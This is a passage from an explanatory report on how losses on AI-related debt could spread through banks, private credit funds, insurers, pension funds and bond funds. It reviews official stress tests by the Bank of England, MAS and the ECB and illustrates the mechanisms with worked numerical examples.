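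That would be a painful year, but the bank would survive. At the same loss rate, AI loans would have to make up almost a third of its assets to wipe out its capital. Large depositors and regulators would act well before its capital ran out. A bank that specialised in lending to data centres could therefore fail even if large, diversified banks were safe.

### Bank loans to private credit funds

Banks also lend to the funds that lend to AI companies. The IMF warned in October 2025 that non-bank financial firms were deepening their ties with banks. It put American and European banks' exposure to hedge funds, private credit groups and similar firms at $4.5 trillion, or about 9% of their loan books on average. According to GlobalCapital's *Non-bank lenders raise ‘spectre’ of risk to stability, warns IMF*, several banks had exposures larger than their tier 1 capital, the highest-quality capital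 they hold to absorb losses.

Most of the $4.5 trillion has little to do with AI, so the total is only an upper limit on the amount tied to AI. If 5% of it financed data centres and chips, directly or indirectly, that would be $225 billion.

When a private credit fund borrows from a bank, the fund's investors take losses before the bank does. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. Its owner puts in $20 million and the fund lends the other $80 million, of which $50 million comes from the fund's investors and $30 million from the bank. The tenant then leaves, the owner defaults and the fund sells the building.

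| Sale price | Owner loses | Fund's investors lose | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| $30 million | $20 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $20 million | $20 million | $50 million | $10 million |

The bank loses money only if the building sells for less than $30 million. If it had made the $80 million loan itself, it would have lost $30 million at a sale price of $50 million. A real fund also holds many loans, so losses from a single failed data centre would rarely reach its bank. Investors in credit funds would usually lose much more than banks, and much sooner, although E15's summary groups the two together.

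Some funds borrow a larger share of their money. US law generally lets BDCs borrow up to two dollars for each dollar of investors' money. At that limit, a fund's loans would have to lose a third of their value before its own lenders lost anything.

Banks could have to supply cash before they take a loss. In the IMF article *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) point out that private credit funds have promised to lend more to their borrowers on demand. Suppose a fund has $100 million of loans and $30 million of bank debt, and has promised to lend another $10 million. In a bad quarter, borrowers draw the full $10 million and investors withdraw $5 million. If the fund can't sell its loans, it may draw the $15 million from its bank, which raises the bank's exposure by 50%, to $45 million, just as the loans look weaker.

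If the bank refuses, the fund has to stop making new loans. Companies with no connection to AI could then lose access to credit because their lender also financed data centres. The IMF economists expect such a squeeze to fall on the companies that need credit most.

Banks also pay other investors to cover losses on some of their loans, in deals that regulators call significant risk transfers. The Bank of England says British regulators are examining the more complex deals. As with the credit derivatives that Greenspan praised in 2002, banks could still bear some of the losses if they have lent to the investors who took on the risk.

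### Insurers and pension funds

Data-centre debt suits insurers because they want long-term investments to cover the pensions they will owe decades from now. Hyperion's bonds, for example, run to 2049 and are rated A+. The BIS says these deals tie insurers and other investors more closely to hyperscalers, but it gives no amounts.

Losses on a weak data centre would have to pass through several layers of protection before reaching an insurer's customers. At Hyperion, the owners' stake and Meta's guarantee would absorb losses first, followed by the insurer's own capital. An insurer can also wait out a fall in bond prices, as long as the borrower keeps paying and the insurer doesn't have to sell.

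Insurers and pension funds may have to sell assets if they also use derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as interest rates. When they lose money on a contract, they have to hand over cash, called margin, often within a day. Vamvakidis and Wu report that both groups have bought more derivatives and more assets that are hard to sell. They also rely more heavily on the same asset managers, which means many of them could sell the same assets at once.

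Suppose a pension fund has $30 million in private loans and $70 million in shares and government bonds. To meet a $14 million margin call, it sells a fifth of its shares and bonds. Private loans then rise from 30% to about 35% of its assets. If its rules cap them at 30%, it has to sell some of the loans, probably at a low price. The need for cash would then cause a loss on any AI debt it sold, even if every data centre tenant paid its rent.

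British pension funds had a crisis of this kind in 2022, when they sold government bonds to meet margin calls and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. In 2026, British government bond yields swung sharply after the Iran conflict began, but the market kept working. The Bank credits this partly to the larger buffers that pension funds' investment vehicles have built up in recent years.

### Investors who want their money back

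A wave of withdrawals has already hit "semi-liquid" private credit funds in 2026. These funds hold loans that take years to repay but let investors ask for some of their money back each quarter. They usually cap withdrawals at about 5% of the fund's value per quarter, and when requests exceed the cap, some investors have to wait.

*Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*, from the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports on a study in which Itay Goldstein and Yao Zeng of the Wharton School examined 52 semi-liquid BDCs. In the second quarter of 2026, the funds paid out more than they took in from new investors for the first time. They held back another $10.7 billion of withdrawal requests.

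That is less than 2% of the roughly $575 billion that all BDCs have lent, so it is small for the industry, though the strain on particular funds could be much greater. The figure may also overstate how much investors want to withdraw, because someone who wants $5,000 and expects to get only half of any request has a reason to ask for $10,000.

Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026) describes the conditions as "run-like". Withdrawal requests are high, little new money is coming in, the loans are hard to sell, and borrowing from banks is expensive. Investors also have a reason to leave early, because the loans rarely trade and funds may overestimate their value. Suppose a fund values its loans at $100 million when they are really worth $90 million. If investors with 20% of the fund leave at the stated value, they take $20 million. The remaining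 investors have $70 million in loans to cover claims of $80 million, so they lose 12.5%, rather than the 10% they would have lost if all investors had shared the loss equally.

The caps slow this process and keep the fund from having to sell loans at whatever price it can get. But they can also make the process worse, because investors who expect a long queue may ask for their money back early. The investors who stay absorb the first losses, because a bank that lent to the fund has a claim ahead of theirs.

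These investors feared for loans to software companies, not data centres. *AI disruption in private credit* found in July that uncertainty about software companies' revenue had not yet affected BDCs' loans to them. Investors still rushed to withdraw their money. Fear about data centres could likewise drain a fund before any tenant missed a payment, even if the fear proved wrong.

### Bond funds

People who own a broad bond fund have probably lent to AI companies without choosing to. An index fund holds each company's bonds in proportion to the amount outstanding, so a company that borrows more gets a larger share of the fund. In November, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all investment-grade company bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In June,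 Fortune (2026) put AI's share of investment-grade issuance at nearly half, which is only possible with a far broader definition of AI debt.

No equity cushion protects these investors, but the losses would be spread thinly. If hyperscaler bonds made up 5.6% of a fund and fell by 20%, a very bad result for companies with such high credit ratings, the fund would lose about 1.1%. A typical investment-grade bond fund would lose 6% or 7% if interest rates rose by one percentage point. The general rise in rates that Dalio described is therefore a bigger danger to the fund's investors than the default of an AI company.

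In the summer of 2026, for example, the spread on SpaceX's ten-year bonds rose by almost 50 basis points, which by itself would cut their price by about 3.5%. A fund with 0.5% of its money in those bonds would have lost less than 0.02% of its value.

Downgrades could cause more trouble by prompting many investors to sell at once. Funds that track investment-grade bonds have to sell a company's bonds once they drop out of the index, and many insurers would want to sell too. The natural buyers are high-yield funds, whose market is much smaller. If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, for example, the price of its bonds could fall well below what its finances justified. Patient buyers would then gain at the expense of the funds that had to sell.

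High-yield funds are becoming more exposed to AI debt. They held very little of it at the end of 2025, but AI companies accounted for 41% of new high-yield borrowing in the first half of 2026. These borrowers are weaker, and many have no older business to fall back on. Buyers of high-yield bonds lost the most in the telecom bust, so they are more likely than index investors to lose heavily on AI debt.

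### When many loans depend on the same customers

Lenders protect themselves by making many loans, which helps only if the loans don't all fail together. Suppose a bank has made ten data-centre loans, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance that at least half fail is less than one in 15,000. If all ten data centres depend on the same tenant, the average loss is the same, but there is a 5% chance that every loan fails, which could destroy the bank.

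AI loans are somewhere between these extremes. Vamvakidis and Wu report on 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which AI companies financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received the money got into trouble, its suppliers would have to lower their own revenue forecasts, and the debt behind the deals would lose value. A fund that had lent to five AI companies might then see those loans lose value together.

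Loans outside the technology sector are also exposed to AI. Power companies have expanded to supply data centres, so the Bank of England advised lenders to reconsider whether loans to utilities would still perform differently from loans to technology companies in a crisis. A bank with no loans to AI companies could still lose money on a loan to a power plant that sells most of its electricity to one data centre.

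### The case that losses would stay contained

Many official assessments have expressed only mild concern. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in the BIS paper *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". In April, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among the growing vulnerabilities that "may be less urgent" than others, such as government debt.

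The main argument for this view is that private credit funds can hold risky loans more safely than banks can. Many institutional investors commit their money for years and can't withdraw it early, so their funds don't have to sell loans in a hurry to repay them. The run-like withdrawals of 2026 hit semi-liquid funds, which are only part of the industry. *AI disruption in private credit* adds that low leverage and claims on borrowers' assets may limit the spread of losses from BDCs, though a few large BDCs have lent to the same companies. A fund that borrows little can lose a lot of its investors' money and still repay its bank.

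The risk to lenders also depends on the tenant. Many of the vehicles' lenders rely on rent from hyperscalers, most of which have ratings of AA- or better and low debt, according to the Bank of England. Microsoft or Alphabet could keep paying for years for a data centre it no longer needed. In those deals, the hyperscaler's shareholders, who have no right to demand their money back, would bear the cost of weak demand. Lenders have much less protection where the tenant is a neocloud or an AI developer that loses money.

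Markets have also been through a partial test recently. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a single week of November, according to Morningstar, before recovering part of it. Hedge funds worsened some of the autumn's market moves by cutting their borrowing. But the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that spillovers between markets had been limited and that the British financial system had been resilient. The episode tested how the system handles falling share prices rather than defaults, so it bears more on Dalio's old worry about investors who borrow to buy shares than on Stroukal's worry about loans.

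Together, these arguments make a strong case that large banks could absorb losses on AI debt by themselves. They are less convincing for private credit funds, because low leverage protects a fund's lenders better than its investors. Retirees with savings in a semi-liquid fund could lose money and wait a long time to withdraw the rest, even if no bank were in danger.

The reassuring judgements are also quickly becoming outdated. The BIS gave its view in January and the IMF in April, before much of the year's borrowing. By November, the Bank of England thought that complex and opaque AI financing was making it "increasingly likely" that trouble in one area would spread to another. It still considered British banks resilient, and its Financial Policy Committee was planning to lower some of their capital requirements.

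## What official stress tests find

Official stress tests suggest that banks in Britain and Singapore could survive a severe AI downturn, and that insurers, pension funds and smaller companies would suffer more. But the authorities mostly modelled AI as the cause of a wider downturn, or private credit as a source of losses. They did not test the debt of data-centre owners separately, so the results are only indirect evidence on Stroukal's question about lenders.

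A stress test estimates how a bank or company would cope with a hypothetical shock. An authority chooses the shock, such as a halving of share prices, estimates its effect on incomes and asset values, and checks whether the bank or company would have enough cash or capital left. The authority does not claim that the shock is likely, and the result depends heavily on which shock it chooses.

### A crash in AI shares

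The Bank of England's July report contains the test closest to Dalio's bubble. Its staff imagined a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, starting in the United States. American share prices fall 45% over six quarters, corporate bond spreads widen by 350 basis points and the dollar stays weak. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points.

Wider credit spreads account for about half of that fall, or roughly 1.1 percentage points. Lower share prices account for only 36%, or roughly 0.8 percentage points, even though the scenario starts with a stock market crash. The Bank concluded that a fall in share prices alone would be unlikely to threaten British financial stability directly.

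The assumed rise in spreads is harsh. The average investment-grade company now pays a spread of less than 80 basis points. If the full increase applied to such companies, even those with no connection to AI would pay a wider spread than Oracle did in November.

The Bank of England assessed lenders by comparison with its 2024 and 2025 bank stress tests, which it judged had already covered economic damage on this scale. British banks came through both. The 2025 test involved a deeper recession, and the Bank also used it to examine banks' lending to private market funds.

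This shortcut works if banks' losses depend mainly on the state of the economy, but not if they have lent heavily to the industry that collapses. Suppose a bank with $100 billion of loans loses 3% of them, or $3 billion, in the older test's general recession. In a milder recession caused by an AI bust, it loses 1% of its ordinary loans and 40% of its AI loans. If it has $2 billion of AI loans, it loses about $1.8 billion, less than in the older test. If it has $10 billion, it loses $4.9 billion, so the older test understated the danger. The two losses are equal when AI loans make up about 5% of the total.

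Bank staff also found that the US and UK government bond markets kept working in the AI scenario, although government debt rose relative to GDP. They warned that strain in those markets could have made the consequences more serious. Investors currently expect AI to raise economic growth, which would make government debts easier to carry. Disappointment about AI could therefore push government bond yields up just as AI companies lose revenue. In the telecom bust, by contrast, interest rates fell quickly.

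### Companies that supply the AI industry

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, tested borrowers as well as banks. Its scenario cut the revenue of companies listed in Singapore by up to 30% and raised their interest rates by up to four percentage points, depending on how exposed each company was to the AI supply chain. About 32% of the companies ended up "at risk" (Tan, 2026, *One-third of Singapore-listed firms at risk in severe AI downturn*). They accounted for about 16% of corporate debt.

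A company counts as at risk if its earnings don't cover its interest, or if it is losing cash and its reserves would cover less than six months of losses. The example below shows why the two shocks do more harm together. The company in it owes $100 million at 4% and earns $9 million a year before interest, and the higher rate applies to all its debt.

| Shock | Earnings | Interest | Interest cover |
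|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9 million | $4 million | 2.25 |
| Earnings fall by a third | $6 million | $4 million | 1.5 |
| Interest rate rises by four points | $9 million | $8 million | 1.1 |
| Both | $6 million | $8 million | 0.75 |

The company survives either shock alone but fails the test when both happen together. This makes the Singapore exercise more relevant to Dalio's warning than a test of falling share prices, because he expects trouble for AI when interest rates are already high.

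The one-third figure is less alarming than it sounds. It probably includes companies that were already struggling, since Tan describes an "increase" in at-risk companies, concentrated among those with heavy debts, expensive equipment or a reliance on short-term loans to run the business. Small companies were also heavily represented because they had thinner profit margins and less cash. The two percentages imply that the average at-risk company owes about 40% as much as the average company that passed. If every at-risk company defaulted and lenders lost 40% of what they were owed, the loss would be about 6.4% of corporate debt. Most would probably not default, and MAS called company balance sheets "generally sound".

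MAS also tested Singapore's banks against a downturn in AI-led growth combined with tensions in the Middle East and found they had enough capital. Most households with debts could cope with a severe shock, though a small share might run short of cash, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026).

These results say little about Oracle or CoreWeave. They are better evidence about the suppliers that would lose orders if the hyperscalers stopped building.

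### Losses that start in private credit

In May the European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a severe shock to private credit around the world, which it called an "illustrative exercise". Insurance Journal (2026) describes its three stages:

1. Financial institutions lose money on their private credit investments.
2. They lose more on loans to software companies in related markets for risky debt.
3. Investors mark down a much wider range of assets, including high-yield bonds and shares.

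Direct losses for euro area institutions were "limited", but wider spillovers were larger, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Insurers lost the most money because they had more invested in private credit, often in debt repaid after other lenders, and also owned many shares. Pension funds lost the most relative to their total assets, while banks fared better than both.

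The ECB linked this danger to AI because private credit funds part of the buildout, but the exercise does not describe a single, consistent AI bust, since some of the software companies that AI threatens would be safer if AI disappointed. Loans to those companies and loans for the buildout could still lose value together if frightened investors sold all risky debt, which is closer to what the ECB simulated in the third stage.

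The Bank of England is running a more ambitious test, which covers private markets. Its governor wrote in *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* that these markets "have not been tested by a macroeconomic stress at their current size". More than 40 firms are taking part, according to *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The firms say how they would respond to a five-year crisis, and the Bank then studies whether their responses would make it worse.

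The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out the crisis, in which geopolitical conflict disrupts trade, energy prices rise and technology companies can't get enough hardware. American shares fall about 35% in the first year. In the second, British GDP bottoms out 4% below its starting point, the Bank's interest rate peaks at 7%, and spreads on high-yield bonds reach about 1,200 basis points. A risky British company would then pay roughly 18% to borrow. Technology companies' revenues fall by 20% and their share prices by half.

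The Alternative Credit Council, which represents private credit managers, calls the scenario "deliberately very severe" in AIMA's *Bank of England publishes scenario for private markets stress test* (2026). Its members would benefit from that description because it would make poor results look less worrying. The Bank considers the scenario about as severe as those in its other tests.

The scenario, though severe, could understate the losses of lenders that financed data centres. A shortage of hardware would help existing chips keep their resale value, whereas an AI bust would create a surplus of chips. Utilities' revenues and share prices both rise 5% in the Bank's scenario, but in an AI bust, a power company that had expanded to supply data centres could lose its largest customers.

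The Bank of England plans to publish results for the whole system and for some types of firm in early 2027. Until then, the exercise provides no evidence about whether private credit funds would pass or fail.

### Why the results differ

| Exercise | Assumed shock | Who is covered | Result | Role of AI and private credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction, Bank of England | American shares −45%, spreads +350 basis points, weaker dollar | British economy, with banks judged by earlier tests | GDP −2.2 points; banks resilient | AI is the trigger; AI debt not separated from other company debt |
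| Listed companies, MAS, in Tan | Revenue down by up to 30%, interest rates up by up to four points | Companies listed in Singapore | 32% at risk, with 16% of corporate debt | AI is the trigger, through lost sales |
| Banks, MAS, in Xinhua | AI-led growth turns down amid Middle East tensions | Singapore's banks | Enough capital | AI is the trigger |
| Private credit, ECB, in Insurance Journal | Severe shock to private credit, then to software loans and wider markets | Euro area banks, insurers and pension funds | Limited direct losses; insurers and pension funds hit hardest | Private credit modelled |
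| Private markets, Bank of England | American shares −35%, British interest rate at 7%, British GDP −4% | More than 40 financial firms | Due in early 2027 | Private credit modelled; AI is part of the background |

The results are more consistent than they seem. MAS tested whether companies could cover their interest and whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses. It found a third of companies at risk but its banks safe, which is possible because a bank can survive having many troubled customers, especially if they owe relatively little. The ECB's ranking is also compatible with the Bank of England's confidence in banks, because insurers and pension funds own more of the assets that fall in price than banks do.

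In the Bank of England's two scenarios, American shares fall further in the AI correction, but the private markets scenario causes a recession in Britain almost twice as large. Companies and households in that scenario also face shortages, 7% inflation and much higher interest rates. A forecast of how far AI shares might fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage to lenders.

All of these tests come from authorities outside the United States, where most AI debt originates. British banks' resilience is weak evidence of how an American regional bank or a fund that has lent to neoclouds would fare under stress.

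### Warnings without a model

Other official statements on AI are quoted alongside these tests but include no estimate of the shock's size. In June the BIS named an AI bust, inflation and strained government finances among the most alarming threats to prosperity, according to The Business Times' *AI bust risks ripple effects from growth to credit, BIS says* (2026). The IMF warned in October that an AI correction could have global consequences. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director at the IMF, said that "resilience is not necessarily safety", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026).

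The ECB's November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* warns that trouble at other financial firms could spread to banks even if the banks own few AI assets. It also says banks are in a strong position to absorb shocks.

These three warnings help identify what might go wrong, but even together they are not a stress test. None shows how large a loss would have to be before a bank or fund failed. The institutions also read the same data and one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached its view independently.

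### What the tests leave out

**Forced sales.** Bank of England staff chose the fall in share prices at the outset of their AI correction scenario, and acknowledged that investors' borrowing and crowded positions could make a real fall worse. The ECB's third stage allows for wider price falls, but it is hard to simulate the price at which a fund would sell private loans that have hardly ever traded. The private markets exercise may do better because the firms have to say what they would sell.

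An authority can test only the loans it knows about. If a bank has financed a data centre only through a private credit fund, a test may apply the loss rate for loans to financial companies, when the real risk is that the data centre will stand empty.

Testing lenders separately can miss the risk that several withdraw at once. Suppose a developer needs $300 million to finish a data centre, and three lenders have each agreed to provide $100 million in stages. Each lender's test might assume that the other two keep paying. If one stops, the building may never open, so the others have a reason to stop as well. If they do, all three have claims on a half-finished building, even though each passed its own test.

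The starting point has also changed since the Bank of England's July report, which used data up to 25 June. By then, a memorandum between the United States and Iran had brought energy prices and bond yields down. By late November, the Bank found government bond yields near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and AI companies had borrowed far more.

The Bank has also been considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). This suggests it does not regard the July comparison as conclusive.

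### Where the tests may overstate the danger

Companies in trouble postpone projects, cut costs and sell what they don't need, so a test that keeps their plans fixed will overestimate the number of failures. Fixed-rate debt would also delay the effect of higher interest rates.

Singapore's definition of "at risk" is also strict, because it counts any company whose earnings don't cover its interest, however much cash it holds. After both shocks, the company in the example above falls $2 million short of its interest bill each year. It would count as at risk even with $20 million in the bank, enough to cover that gap for ten years.

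Interest rates might also move differently in an AI bust. In the private markets scenario, central banks raise rates because shortages push up prices. Data centres in a bust would need fewer chips and less electrical equipment, which would reduce inflation and could let central banks cut rates. The Bank's scenario is more useful for testing whether funds can survive a severe recession than for predicting what an AI bust would look like.

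Lenders can adjust too, and some profit from a crisis by buying assets at low prices. The Bank asks participants in its private markets exercise when they would do this and whether they would need outside funding. In a paper for an ECB conference, Apollo economist Slok (2026) argues that insurers and pension funds make the AI boom safer because they can wait for long-term investments to pay off. He cites research finding that insurers steadied asset prices during downturns. Apollo is a large investor in private credit, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

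Slok's argument and the ECB's finding that insurers lose most can both be right. The ECB's simulation includes falls in market prices, so insurers may eventually lose less than it estimates if they keep their bonds and the borrowers pay.

Waiting works only if the investment recovers. Slok gives the example of a data centre with a useful life of 20 years, but the Bank of England points out that a building can become outdated much sooner if it can't house the latest chips. An insurer may also run short of capital before prices recover. In the private markets scenario, a large life insurer outside Britain suffers losses that put its survival in doubt, and investors start to wonder which other institutions are in trouble.
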